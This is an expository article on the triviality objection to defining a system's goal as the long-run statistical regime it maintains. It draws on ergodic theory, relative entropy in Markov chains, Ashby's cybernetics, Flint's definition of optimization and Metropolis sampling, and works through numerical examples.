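# The triviality objection to reading goals off stationary behavior

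## Stationary behavior and the idea that a goal is a maintained regime

The triviality objection is an argument against defining a system's goal as whatever statistical pattern the system keeps up over a long time. Researchers in theoretical neuroscience, control engineering and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are) often want to speak of a system's goal without first settling whether the system has a mind, and this definition is one way to do so. The objection is that a vast class of systems keeps up such a pattern, including many that nobody would say have goals. A die thrown forever shows each face a fixed share of the time, and a rock in the desert warms by day and cools by night around a steady average. If the die and the rock have goals in the same sense as a patrolling robot or a living cell, the definition doesn't distinguish systems with goals from systems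 without them.

The argument depends on a few ideas from ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the long-run averages of systems that change over time.

### States, dynamics and invariant distributions

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment. The state of a lead ball bobbing on a spring, the opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011), consists of the ball's position and momentum. The *dynamics* is the rule that takes each state to the next. The ball's rule is deterministic, but other rules give only probabilities for the next state. If those probabilities depend only on the present state, the process is a *Markov chain*.

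A crude model of a room with a noisy thermostat is a Markov chain with two states, warm and cool. Suppose that each minute a warm room has a 10% chance of turning cool, and a cool room has a 30% chance of turning warm. If the room is warm with probability 0.75 now, the probability that it is warm a minute later is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The room keeps switching between states, but these probabilities stay the same. A distribution that the dynamics leaves unchanged is called an *invariant distribution*. Similarly, if a weighted die shows a six with probability 0.25 and every other face with probability 0.15, and no throw affects the next, those six probabilities are its invariant distribution.

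A process is *ergodic* when its long-run time averages are the same from almost every starting state and equal the averages over one invariant distribution. Throwing the weighted die is ergodic because almost every endless run of throws shows a six a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that someone draws one of two dice, one fair and one weighted, and throws that die forever. The long-run share of sixes is then either a sixth or a quarter, depending on the draw, so the process as a whole is not ergodic.

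A deterministic system can be ergodic. For example, a point on a circle of circumference 1 might jump ahead by the square root of 2, minus 1 (about 0.4142), at every step. Because the jump is an irrational fraction of the circle, the point never lands in the same place twice, and in the long run its visits spread evenly around the circle, so that a tenth of them fall in any given tenth. If the jump were exactly one quarter, the point would cycle through the same four spots forever, and a given tenth of the circle would receive either a quarter of the visits or none, depending on where the point started.

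*Mixing* is a stronger property than ergodicity, and it concerns the state at a single late moment rather than an average over time. In a mixing process, the distribution of the state approaches the invariant distribution over time, whatever spread-out distribution the process began with. The thermostat chain is mixing. If the room is certainly cool at the start, the probability that it is warm rises to 0.30 after one minute, 0.48 after two, and about 0.745 after ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates mixing with an example from the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, in which a shot of scotch is stirred into a glass of water until every part of the glass holds the same concentration. The rotation is ergodic but not mixing, because it moves every point on the circle by the same amount. If the possible starting points fill an arc covering a tenth of the circle, they still fill an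 arc of the same length a million steps later.

### Birkhoff's theorem

Physicists since Ludwig Boltzmann had treated averages over time as equal to averages over states, and for some sixty years they lacked a good reason for doing so. As Moore recounts in *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics* (2015), John von Neumann and George Birkhoff supplied one almost simultaneously, in papers that appeared in 1931 and 1932. Birkhoff's version is the one that matters here. For an ergodic process, the average of a quantity along one endless run equals the average of that quantity over the invariant distribution, for almost every starting state:

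$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} f(T^k x)=\int f\,d\mu$$

Here $x$ is the starting state, $T$ is the dynamics, $T^k x$ is the state after $k$ steps, $\mu$ is the invariant distribution, and $f$ is any quantity with a finite average. If $f$ is 1 when the state lies in some region $A$ and 0 otherwise, the left side is the share of time the system spends in $A$, and the right side is $\mu(A)$, the weight the invariant distribution gives to $A$. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Birkhoff ergodic theorem* gives a more general form that doesn't assume ergodicity, in which the time average still exists for almost every starting state but may differ from one to another.

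The formula assumes deterministic dynamics, but it also covers the die if we treat an infinite sequence of throws as a single state and let $T$ delete the first throw and move the rest up one place. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, says in *types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* that random processes and measure-preserving systems (those whose dynamics leave a distribution unchanged) are essentially the same thing from two perspectives.

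Birkhoff's theorem has two limits that carry over to anything built on it. First, "almost every" allows exceptions of total probability zero, such as a run in which the die shows a six forever. Second, because $\mu$ itself determines what has probability zero, the theorem gives no information about starting states to which the regime assigns no weight, so it doesn't imply that a system pushed right out of its usual range will come back.

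The theorem's other limit is that it describes an endless run and guarantees nothing about any finite one. Krengel (1978), in *On the speed of convergence in the ergodic theorem*, proved that for any ergodic invertible transformation of the unit interval and any rate of convergence, some continuous quantity has averages that converge more slowly. Ryzhikov (2023), in *Slow Convergences of Ergodic Averages*, gave a new proof of a form of the result in which the quantity records whether the state lies in a certain region. So even the share of time spent in a region can converge arbitrarily slowly. In many ordinary cases, averages converge much faster. In 100 throws of the weighted die, the share of sixes has a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points around 25%, and in 10,000 throws about 0.4. This reliability comes from the independence of the throws, and ergodicity alone would not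 guarantee it.

### Why a goal might be a distribution

The most familiar way to define a goal from behavior is as an end state or a small set of end states. Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, describes optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the state space, and Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes a target set of configurations that a system tends toward. This definition fits a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, or a program that searches for the square root of two and stops when it is close enough.

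It suits other cases badly. A heart that settles into one state has stopped, a guard who finds the best post and stays there is no longer patrolling, and the temperature of a room with a noisy thermostat keeps fluctuating around the set point. The target set could be defined as the heart's whole cycle or the guard's whole route, but that would not specify how time is divided within it. A guard who spends 99% of the night at one gate and hurries around the rest of the fence in the remaining time visits the same places as a guard who covers the fence evenly.

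A distribution records the difference. If a system repeats a cycle of $N$ states exactly, its ergodic distribution gives each state weight $1/N$, and every long-run average is the plain mean around the cycle. *Coexistence and extinction in flow-kick systems*, a 2025 paper in population ecology, uses this fact to compute the average growth rates of species whose numbers rise and fall periodically.

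Engineers already set goals of this sort. In ergodic control, a method for planning robot movements, the designer specifies a target distribution over space, and the robot's trajectory should match it on average over time. *Volumetric Ergodic Control* (2025) applies the method to search tasks and to a robot arm that wipes a surface, with the time spent in any region proportional to the target density there. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts ergodic control, which distributes a trajectory's time across space, with coverage methods that distribute the robots themselves. The closest case to a patrol is *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), which scores a trajectory by a measure $\Phi$ of the mismatch between the target distribution $\phi$ and $c$, the fraction of time a robot spends at each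 point. An exact match is possible only in the limit of infinite time, as *Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (2025) points out, so in practice planners reduce the mismatch over a finite run.

In theoretical neuroscience, Karl Friston's free energy principle expresses a similar idea. It holds that systems that persist, and that a statistical boundary separates from their surroundings, can be described as minimizing surprise. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the premise that an adaptive creature must keep to a limited repertoire of states, which a fish out of water has left. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2012) goes further. It says that every policy, or flow through the space of states, has a value function equal to the logarithm of the ergodic density, so the more often the system visits a state in the long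 run, the higher that state's value. The paper is about agents that evolution or engineering has equipped with a cost function, but the formula needs only a long-run density, so it also applies to the weighted die. It gives a six a value of about −1.39 and any other face about −1.90, as if the die preferred sixes.

### The regime definition and the objection to it

Stated exactly, the regime definition of a goal is this:

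> A system has the distribution $\mu$ as its goal if and only if $\mu$ is invariant under the system's dynamics and, from almost every starting state, the long-run share of time the system spends in each region $A$ equals $\mu(A)$.

A variant puts the long-run average of some quantity, such as a mean temperature of 20 degrees, in place of the whole distribution.

In ergodic control, engineers specify the target $\phi$ before the robot moves, so the robot can miss it. The regime definition has no separate $\phi$ and takes the goal from the behavior $c$. This sets $\phi$ equal to $c$, so the mismatch $\Phi$ is zero for every trajectory and no system can fail at its goal.

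McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, simulated an agent on a ring of 16 cells, with a one-bit chemical sensor and a one-bit motor, and gave it an "intention" in the form of a probability distribution over the cells. In runs of 500 steps, none of the versions they tested spent its time in proportions close to the intended ones, because at each step the agent headed for the cells it ranked highest. Under the regime definition, the agent's goal would be the distribution it produced, not the one its designers gave it.

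*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) avoids the difficulty by defining a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience. The ordering also ranks distributions that the agent never brings about, so the agent can fail at its goal.

The triviality objection itself takes three steps.

1. Every ergodic process has a regime. By Birkhoff's theorem its time averages settle on one invariant distribution, from almost every start.
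2. Every ergodic process maintains that regime. The dynamics leaves the distribution unchanged, and no finite run of odd results can alter the long-run averages.
3. Therefore, by the regime definition, every ergodic process has its own regime as its goal, and this includes the die, the rotating point and (in a stable climate) the rock.

As a Markov chain approaches its stationary regime, the relative entropy of its current distribution with respect to the stationary one never rises. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution lies from another, so the process looks like progress toward a target.

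The objection also applies to processes that are not ergodic. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the state space of any measure-preserving system divides into parts on each of which the dynamics is ergodic. In the example of the two dice in the drawer, the process as a whole has no single regime, but each die has one, so each die has a goal under this definition.

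*Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the agent foundations group Dovetail, describes a related but older and cruder complaint, that one could take any trajectory and declare its exact outcome to be what the system was optimizing for. The page does not treat this as a serious threat, though it suggests that a good definition would deal with it. The regime definition partly does, since a regime is a stable statistical fact about the dynamics and not a label attached to one outcome afterwards. But it cannot distinguish the dynamics of an agent from those of a die.

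The same page also contains what looks like the opposite worry, that optimization is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems because trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space. The two worries are compatible. An ergodic system cannot settle permanently in a region that carries only part of the invariant distribution's weight, so no such region can be its goal in the end-state sense. But it always has a long-run distribution, so it automatically has a goal if goals are defined as distributions instead of regions.

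Living things inspired the definition, but a die meets its conditions better than a person does. McGregor and colleagues think most biological systems are far from ergodic, since a person is unlikely to have exactly the same waking sensory state twice, although something like core body temperature may come close. *Temporal organization in living systems* likewise notes that living systems are often non-stationary, meaning that their statistics drift, and that researchers can observe them only for finite periods.

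Step 2, where "maintain" means only that the statistics persist, is the most open to challenge of the three steps. Saving the definition requires more than persistence. The main candidates are recovery after a displacement, survival of the regime when the surroundings change, experiments that cut or rewire causal links, comparison with what would happen without the supposed optimizer, and better predictions from describing a goal than from describing the dynamics alone.

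## How any ergodic process can be said to optimize its own invariant distribution

Every Markov chain with an invariant distribution has a quantity that never rises from one step to the next. A die therefore shows the progress toward something that optimization normally involves, as well as stable averages. It approaches its long-run behavior as surely as a thermostat does, and reaches it faster.

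### Relative entropy along a Markov chain

Let $\pi$ be the chain's invariant distribution (the usual symbol for Markov chains) and $p$ the distribution of its state at the present moment. The quantity is the relative entropy of $p$ with respect to $\pi$:

$$D(p\|\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the sum is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the chain is known to be in state $x$, the sum reduces to $\ln(1/\pi(x))$, so a chain known to start in a rare state starts far from the invariant distribution.

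One step of the chain turns $p$ into $pP$, where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$. We can see why the relative entropy cannot rise by comparing the joint distributions of the present and next states in two copies of the chain, one started from $p$ and the other from $\pi$. The pair $(x,y)$ has probability $p(x)P(x,y)$ in the first copy and $\pi(x)P(x,y)$ in the second. The factor $P(x,y)$ cancels in the ratio, so the relative entropy between the two joint distributions is $D(p\|\pi)$.

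The same joint probabilities also factor backward, into the probability of the next state $y$ times the probability that the chain came from $x$, given that it is now at $y$. If $R_p(x|y)$ and $R_\pi(x|y)$ are these backward probabilities in the two copies, then

$$D(p\|\pi)=D(pP\|\pi)+\sum_y (pP)(y)\,D\big(R_p(\cdot|y)\,\|\,R_\pi(\cdot|y)\big)$$

The last term is never negative because it is an average of relative entropies, so $D(pP\|\pi)\le D(p\|\pi)$. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which applying the same random operation to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart.

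Merhav (2010), in *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, gives essentially this derivation and stresses how little it assumes. The chain needs only an invariant distribution, not *detailed balance*, the condition that in the long run it makes each transition as often as the reverse one. The relative entropy between any two distributions evolving under the same chain also never rises, so the invariant distribution isn't special in this respect. Any two forecasts about the chain made from different starting points become harder to tell apart or stay as they were.

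### A chain with three states

Suppose a chain moves among states A, B and C with these probabilities:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Its invariant distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For state B, for example, the incoming probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Apart from the requirement that they preserve this distribution, the rows are arbitrary. A chain that starts at C then develops as follows:

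| Step | Probability of A, B, C | Relative entropy to the regime (nats) | Ordinary entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.609 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.255 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.233, 0.267 | 0.018 | 1.039 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.322, 0.178 | 0.002 | 1.019 |
| Limit | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 1.030 |

The backward term equals the first drop in relative entropy, from 1.609 to 0.255 nats. Here the chain certainly came from C. In the stationary regime, a chain found at A came from C with probability 0.2, and a chain found at B came from C with probability 1/3. The average discrepancy is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 3 = 1.354 nats, which matches the drop. At each later step, the error in the probability of B changes sign and shrinks by a factor of three, and the relative entropy shrinks by a factor of about nine.

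Ordinary entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, instead overshoots its final value and comes back down. If the chain starts with equal probabilities for all three states, its entropy drops from 1.099 to 1.019 nats in one step, so a rule that defined optimization as the narrowing of a distribution would also count this chain as an optimizer.

The previous section's weighted die shows a six a quarter of the time. If it shows a six now, its relative entropy to its invariant distribution is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The thermostat's room is cool a quarter of the time, so if it is certainly cool now, its relative entropy also starts at 1.386 nats. The die's relative entropy falls to exactly zero after one throw, because the next face doesn't depend on the last, while the room's is still 0.446 nats after one minute and never quite reaches zero. If falling relative entropy were enough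 to show that a process pursues a goal, the die would count as pursuing its goal better than the thermostat.

It is also unclear which quantity such a process would be minimizing. Merhav shows that a family of measures, one for each convex function, has the same one-way behavior. One of them is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which in the example above takes the values 0.8, 0.2, 0.067, 0.022. Two of these measures can give opposite rankings of which distribution is closer to the regime, and the dynamics provides no basis for choosing between them. For example, (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) is closer than (0.5, 0.5, 0) by relative entropy, at 0.131 nats against 0.255, but farther away by absolute differences, at 0.25 against 0.2.

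### When relative entropy reaches zero and when it never moves

A quantity that never rises may stay constant. *Temporal Entropy Evolution in Stochastic and Delayed Dynamics* (Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska, 2023) reviews when it converges to zero. If the quantity is finite at the start, it does so exactly when the process is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that the total absolute difference between the current density and the stationary one shrinks to zero from every starting density. For a Markov chain with finitely many states and a unique stationary distribution that gives every state positive probability, asymptotic stability is equivalent to mixing, but in general it is a stronger property.

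Invertible dynamics lies at the other extreme. If each state has exactly one predecessor, the next state determines the previous one, so the backward term vanishes and the relative entropy stays constant. Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska prove this in *Effects of Noise on Entropy Evolution*. Relative entropy cannot rise as a process runs forward, and the same theorem applies to an invertible process run backward, so its relative entropy cannot fall either. A chain that cycles 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 from a known start stays at ln 3 = 1.099 nats. The rotating point of the previous section stays at ln 10 = 2.303 nats if it starts somewhere in an arc that covers a tenth of the circle. Both processes are ergodic, yet the distribution of the state at a given moment never gets closer to the invariant distribution.

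Gibbs's glass of scotch and water falls between these cases. Suppose the scotch fills a tenth of the glass and the stirring is an idealized flow that could be run in reverse. The process is mixing and stretches the scotch into ever finer filaments, but each point still holds either scotch or water, so the relative entropy of the exact distribution stays at ln 10. It approaches zero only if we divide the glass into small cells and record the average concentration in each. So in a deterministic, reversible world, the apparent progress toward equilibrium depends on averaging out fine detail.

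Noise has the same effect without any such choice. Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska add Gaussian white noise to systems of differential equations and find that, under standard regularity conditions, the relative entropy now falls to zero whenever a stationary density exists. One of their cases is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a bead that a spring pulls back toward a center while surrounding molecules jostle it. If the bead's position starts with its usual spread $s$ but a mean displaced by $m$, then

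$$D(t)=\frac{m^2}{2s^2}\,e^{-2\gamma t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the spring draws the bead back. More noise widens $s$ and lowers the starting value, but it has no influence on the exponent. The authors found it surprising that the rate of convergence doesn't depend on the amplitude of the noise, as long as there is some.

The result depends on a complete description of the state. Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska find that when the dynamics contains delays, the relative entropy can oscillate and may never approach equilibrium. A heating system with a long lag between the boiler and the radiators has such a delay. Its room temperature alone doesn't form a Markov chain, so the relative entropy of that temperature could rise for a while even when the system is working as intended. If the state also included the water in the pipes, the relative entropy would again never rise.

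### Having a regime, approaching it and doing well

Saying that a process optimizes for its regime can mean that the regime exists, that some quantity changes in only one direction, or that the process does better than the alternatives.

Invariant distributions exist under weak conditions. By the Krylov–Bogolyubov theorem, every continuous map of a compact metric space to itself has one. A region of ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. To prove the theorem, one follows any starting point for $n$ steps and gives each visited position a weight of $1/n$. Moving this distribution forward by one step removes one position and adds another, so it changes very little when $n$ is large. Compactness guarantees that some sequence of these distributions, with $n$ increasing, has a limit, and continuity guarantees that the map leaves the limit unchanged. The theorem covers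 the map that leaves every point where it is, for which every distribution is invariant. Because it requires a bounded space, it doesn't cover a spacecraft that recedes from Earth forever, and in that case no probability distribution over distances stays the same.

A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that never rises, or one that never falls, as a process runs. Engineers use these functions to prove that a system is stable. For example, the energy of a ball rolling with friction in a bowl is a Lyapunov function. An engineer can use one to work out where a system is heading, but not whether that outcome is good. A constant also satisfies the definition, so every process has at least one Lyapunov function. For the rotating point, relative entropy is no more informative than a constant.

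We can say that a process does better than the alternatives only if we have a score and something to compare it with. A second process that jumps to A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at every step has an invariant distribution and a relative entropy that never rises, just as the three-state chain does. The three-state chain scores higher than the second process if the score is the share of time spent in A (0.5 against 0.2), but lower if it is the share of time spent in C (0.2 against 0.5). The properties they share cannot imply that either process is better, because they would imply the same of the other.

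Scoring each process by its distance from its own invariant distribution avoids the contradiction, but only because every mixing chain then gets a perfect score in the long run. If the two processes are scored against each other's invariant distributions, both end up 0.275 nats away. The score has to be specified before the behavior is considered, as it is in ergodic control.

In machine learning, a process can approach its stationary distribution without achieving a good score. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics and other Markov Processes* (2025) treats the training of a model as a Markov process and derives a limit on the gap between its error on training data and its error on new data. The derivation requires only that the process approach its stationary distribution monotonically, not that it be close to it, so the result applies to a broad class of training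 methods. According to the paper, more noise reduces the gap but doesn't necessarily improve the error on new data, and may worsen the error on training data. A noisy training run can therefore move steadily toward its stationary distribution and still produce a poor model. Researchers can recognize this failure because they specified a loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, separately from the stationary distribution.

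### Earlier arguments that reach almost everything

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, accepted a conclusion close to the one the triviality objection treats as absurd. His *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) starts from the premises that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most of a system's states are not equilibria (Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the core of the argument). A system moving to equilibrium therefore goes from a larger number of states to a smaller number, leaving some and keeping others. Ashby calls this selection in a "purely objective sense" and concludes that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". From this he argues that any isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments.

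Ashby's premise is too strong. In his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which conserve energy, can pass through essentially all of their available states without going to equilibrium. He still thinks Ashby's idea has merit, and proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states toward which nearby states converge. Replacing it with "invariant distribution" would cover the chaotic systems too, but would remove the step that made Ashby's argument persuasive. The three-state chain settles into a distribution but returns to A, B and C forever, so it rejects no states and selects nothing in Ashby's sense. The regime definition therefore covers more systems than Ashby's argument did, with weaker justification.

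Ashby's best-known device, the homeostat, also did more than settle into equilibrium. In his introduction to a reprint of Ashby's essay, Jeffrey Goldstein explains that the homeostat had a few essential variables that had to stay within a working range. When a change in the environment pushed them out of that range, a higher level of the machine randomly reset the connections below it. The homeostat survived only if the new arrangement worked. It could fail because the working range existed before the behavior.

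Readers raised similar objections to Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that tends from a broad set of configurations toward a small target set despite disturbances. One example was a metal bar that is hot at one end. Its temperature evens out from nearly any initial pattern, and does so again after someone heats the bar in a new place. Another was a leaf in the sun, which turns yellow from nearly any healthy starting condition and eventually becomes dirt. One reader generalized from the bar, arguing that every closed physical system would trivially be an optimizing system, with the second law of thermodynamics as the true optimizer.

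The second-law objection is a special case of the relative-entropy argument. For an isolated system, Merhav explains, the invariant distribution is uniform over the accessible states. If there are $N$ of them and $H$ is the ordinary entropy, then

$$D(p\|\pi)=\ln N-H(p)$$

so a fall in relative entropy is the same thing as a rise in entropy. For a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, relative entropy corresponds instead to the free energy that the system has in excess of its equilibrium value. That is the free energy of thermodynamics, and a cup of tea loses it as it cools.

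Flint's essay answers the second-law version. Nearly all possible configurations of the universe are at or near maximum entropy, so the target set is almost as large as the set of starting points, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The same reasoning applies to the bar and the leaf if the system includes their surroundings.

Flint's answer works only if states are defined in detail. Suppose a box holds 100 gas particles, and call it balanced if the left half contains between 45 and 55 of them. If a state specifies only the number of particles on the left, 11 of the 101 states are balanced, so the gas moves toward a small target. If a state specifies which half each particle is in, about 73% of the $2^{100}$ states are balanced, so the target covers most of the space. The reader who raised the metal bar example made this point about the universe, which is an extremely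 powerful optimizer by the first count and not an optimizer by the second. That reader thought the coarser count was usually better, because people care about the large-scale states.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* compares its problem of trivial targets to the familiar problem in decision theory that any sequence of choices looks optimal under some utility function. It is more permissive than the objectors, accepting that even very simple systems with attractors are optimizers and relying on the narrower concept of an agent to pick out the interesting ones. This position is consistent, but it means that optimization alone cannot distinguish a goal-directed system from a ball in a bowl.

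### Whether ergodic systems can optimize at all

Dovetail also worried that ergodic systems cannot optimize, because their trajectories spread out. But people and machines do optimize in a physical world whose laws are often ergodic, so the page suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. Reconciling the worry with the result that every chain approaches its regime requires specifying what approaches it, for how long, and in which part of the world.

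In the three-state chain, only the distribution approaches anything. After three steps the relative entropy is 0.002 nats, but the chain itself keeps moving, and it returns to C once every five steps on average. Someone who watches every step always knows the current state, so for this observer the relative entropy is $\ln(1/\pi(x))$, which is 0.693 at A, 1.204 at B and 1.609 at C. It jumps among these values forever without any downward trend. The steady fall in the earlier table describes a forecast made at step 0 and never updated. (Friston's theory does describe the motion of the state itself, by writing part of its average drift as ascent on log probability.)

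Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, raises a similar concern about entropy. In the standard theory, the entropy of a single state is undefined until someone supplies a distribution, yet how much work a machine can do shouldn't depend on an observer's beliefs. Algorithmic thermodynamics defines entropy for the state itself, roughly as the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. A gas with all its particles in one place has a short description and therefore low entropy. This definition makes it meaningful to say that one particular state has become more orderly. It doesn't support the idea that a closed system moves toward order, because a version of the second law makes large decreases in this entropy unlikely too.

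The time scale also matters. Suppose that each second one of the 100 gas particles, chosen at random, crosses to the other half of the box. A gas that starts with every particle on the left evens out within minutes. Markov chain theory implies that it will eventually return to its starting state, but the average wait is $2^{100}$ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years. Over any period that people care about, the movement is in one direction, so a process can spread out over the whole state space and still make a long, orderly approach to some part of it. Flint similarly concedes that a sealed chamber with a working machine inside will eventually run out of power and decay, so one should either assume an outside power source or specify a time limit.

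The remaining distinction is between a closed system and its parts. Daniel C starts by treating optimization as entropy reduction, as when scattered building materials end up as a house whatever their initial arrangement. Under reversible physics, this cannot happen to the world as a whole, because distinct initial microstates must lead to distinct final ones. The same fact counts against Ashby's claim about isolated systems, if we describe them in full detail. A part of the world can still lose entropy. According to the post, the optimizing agent can release waste heat into the environment, absorb the disorder into its own memory, or use information it already has about the part it is changing.

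A two-bit example shows how the last of these works. One bit is an agent's memory and the other is the object to be optimized. Both start with the same random value, so the pair has one bit of entropy. The agent then flips the object if the memory holds a 1. The object always ends up as 0, so its entropy drops from one bit to zero. The pair still has one bit of entropy, all of it in the memory. The operation is reversible and leaves the uniform distribution over the four possible pairs unchanged, so the pair's relative entropy with respect to that distribution stays constant while the object reliably reaches a target. Applying the same rule again turns the object back into a copy of the memory, and the object's entropy returns to one bit.

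If the object starts out random and the memory starts out blank, the agent can swap their contents instead, which leaves the object at 0 and the random bit in memory. Maxwell's demon does much the same on a larger scale. This imaginary being sorts gas particles by opening and closing a small door, and it has to keep a record of where each particle came from.

These distinctions remove the apparent contradiction. The distribution of an ergodic process can approach a regime while its state keeps wandering, and part of a closed system can become more orderly for a time while the whole does not. But the distinctions don't separate agents from rocks. A hot rock that cools on a winter night ends up near the temperature of the air whatever its temperature at dusk, and it loses entropy by releasing heat into its environment, which is the first of Daniel C's three methods. If we measure entropy only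 in the part that changes, the rock counts as optimized, and so does a house that builders put up in a sealed chamber. Including the surroundings rules out both, because total entropy rises in each case.

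## Why a long-run distribution does not single out a goal

The objection so far has been that the regime definition gives goals to things that have none. The definition also does not single out the goal of a system that has one, because the same invariant distribution is compatible with many different goals, and with having none.

### Different dynamics with the same distribution

The three-state chain of the previous section spends half its time at A, 30% at B and 20% at C. A spinner that selects a fresh state at every step with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the same regime. So does a chain with these transition probabilities:

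| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.4333 | 0.1667 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

For state A, the incoming probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4333 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.5, and B and C balance in the same way. But the three processes move differently:

| Average per 100 steps | Spinner | Three-state chain | Circulating chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at A, B, C | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
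| Moves A to B / B to A | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 17 / 13 |
| Moves B to C / C to B | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 12 / 8 |
| Moves C to A / A to C | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 12 / 8 |
| Repeats of C | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On each link of the circulating chain, moves in the direction from A to B to C and back to A outnumber the reverse moves by four per 100 steps, so the chain completes a net circuit about once every 25 steps.

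Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2012) describe the general construction in *Improving the Asymptotic Performance of Markov Chain Monte-Carlo by Inserting Vortices*. They add a small amount to the long-run frequency of each move in one direction around a loop and subtract the same amount from each move in the other direction. Every state gains as many arrivals as it loses, so the invariant distribution does not change. The amount here is 0.02, and anything up to 0.1 in either direction would also work. A chain with 100 states can have up to 4,851 independent circulations of this kind.

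Suppose a robot collects a parcel at A and delivers it whenever it goes straight on to B. The circulating chain makes 17 deliveries per 100 steps, and the chain with the circulation reversed makes 13. When the circulation is as strong as possible, the figures are 25 and 5. The robot's owner would care about these differences, but the invariant distribution is the same in every case.

A two-state chain has no loop to circulate around, but its long-run distribution still doesn't determine how often it switches states. If the thermostat's room had its chances of cooling and warming each minute reduced from 10% and 30% to 1% and 3%, it would still be warm three quarters of the time but would switch a tenth as often.

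Different continuous processes can also share the same stationary density. *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2015) proves that, under mild conditions, a single formula covers every continuous Markov process with a given stationary density. The formula has two adjustable parts, one for the noise and one for the circulation.

A defender of the regime definition could add the previous position to the state, so that the regime becomes a distribution over pairs of successive states. That distribution determines the whole chain, so the "goal" would be a complete description of what the system does, and calling it a goal would add nothing to the transition table.

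### A target that leaves no trace

People sometimes choose an invariant distribution first and then build a process to fit it. Bayesian statisticians and statistical physicists, for example, often need averages over a distribution too complicated to handle directly. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, they write down the target distribution π, construct a chain that has π as its invariant distribution, and average along one long run. Birkhoff's theorem justifies using this average.

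The best-known construction is the Metropolis rule. At each step, a computer proposes a move from the current state $x$ to another state $y$. If $\pi(y)$ is at least as large as $\pi(x)$, the chain moves to $y$. Otherwise it moves with probability $\pi(y)/\pi(x)$, or else stays at $x$. This version assumes that a proposal from $x$ to $y$ is as likely as one from $y$ to $x$. The rule uses only ratios of weights, so an engineer who knows that the states should have weights 5, 3 and 2 doesn't need to know their sum. A problem with 1,000 two-valued variables has $2^{1000}$ states, too many for any computer to add up their weights one by one.

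Suppose π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for states A, B and C, and a coin toss proposes one of the other two states. From A, the coin proposes B half the time and the rule accepts with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chain moves to B with probability 0.3. It moves to C with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and stays at A with probability 0.5. From B, the rule accepts every proposal to move to A and two thirds of the proposals to move to C. From C, it accepts every proposal. The resulting transition probabilities are exactly those of the three-state chain.

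The previous section introduced those rows as one arbitrary choice among many that preserve π, and the table does not show that an engineer's rule generates them. A molecule that hops among three shapes with the same probabilities would produce every sequence of states as often as the sampler does, so no record of the output, however long, can show whether anyone chose π as a target.

In *Non-reversible Metropolis-Hastings*, Bierkens (2014) extends the rule to chains that circulate and makes an observation he calls trivial. If every possible move in a chain can also happen in reverse, the chain's own moves can serve as the proposals, its invariant distribution as the target and its circulation as the specified one. The rule then accepts every proposal and reproduces the chain. So we can describe the weighted die as a sampler that proposes the die's own throws and accepts all of them.

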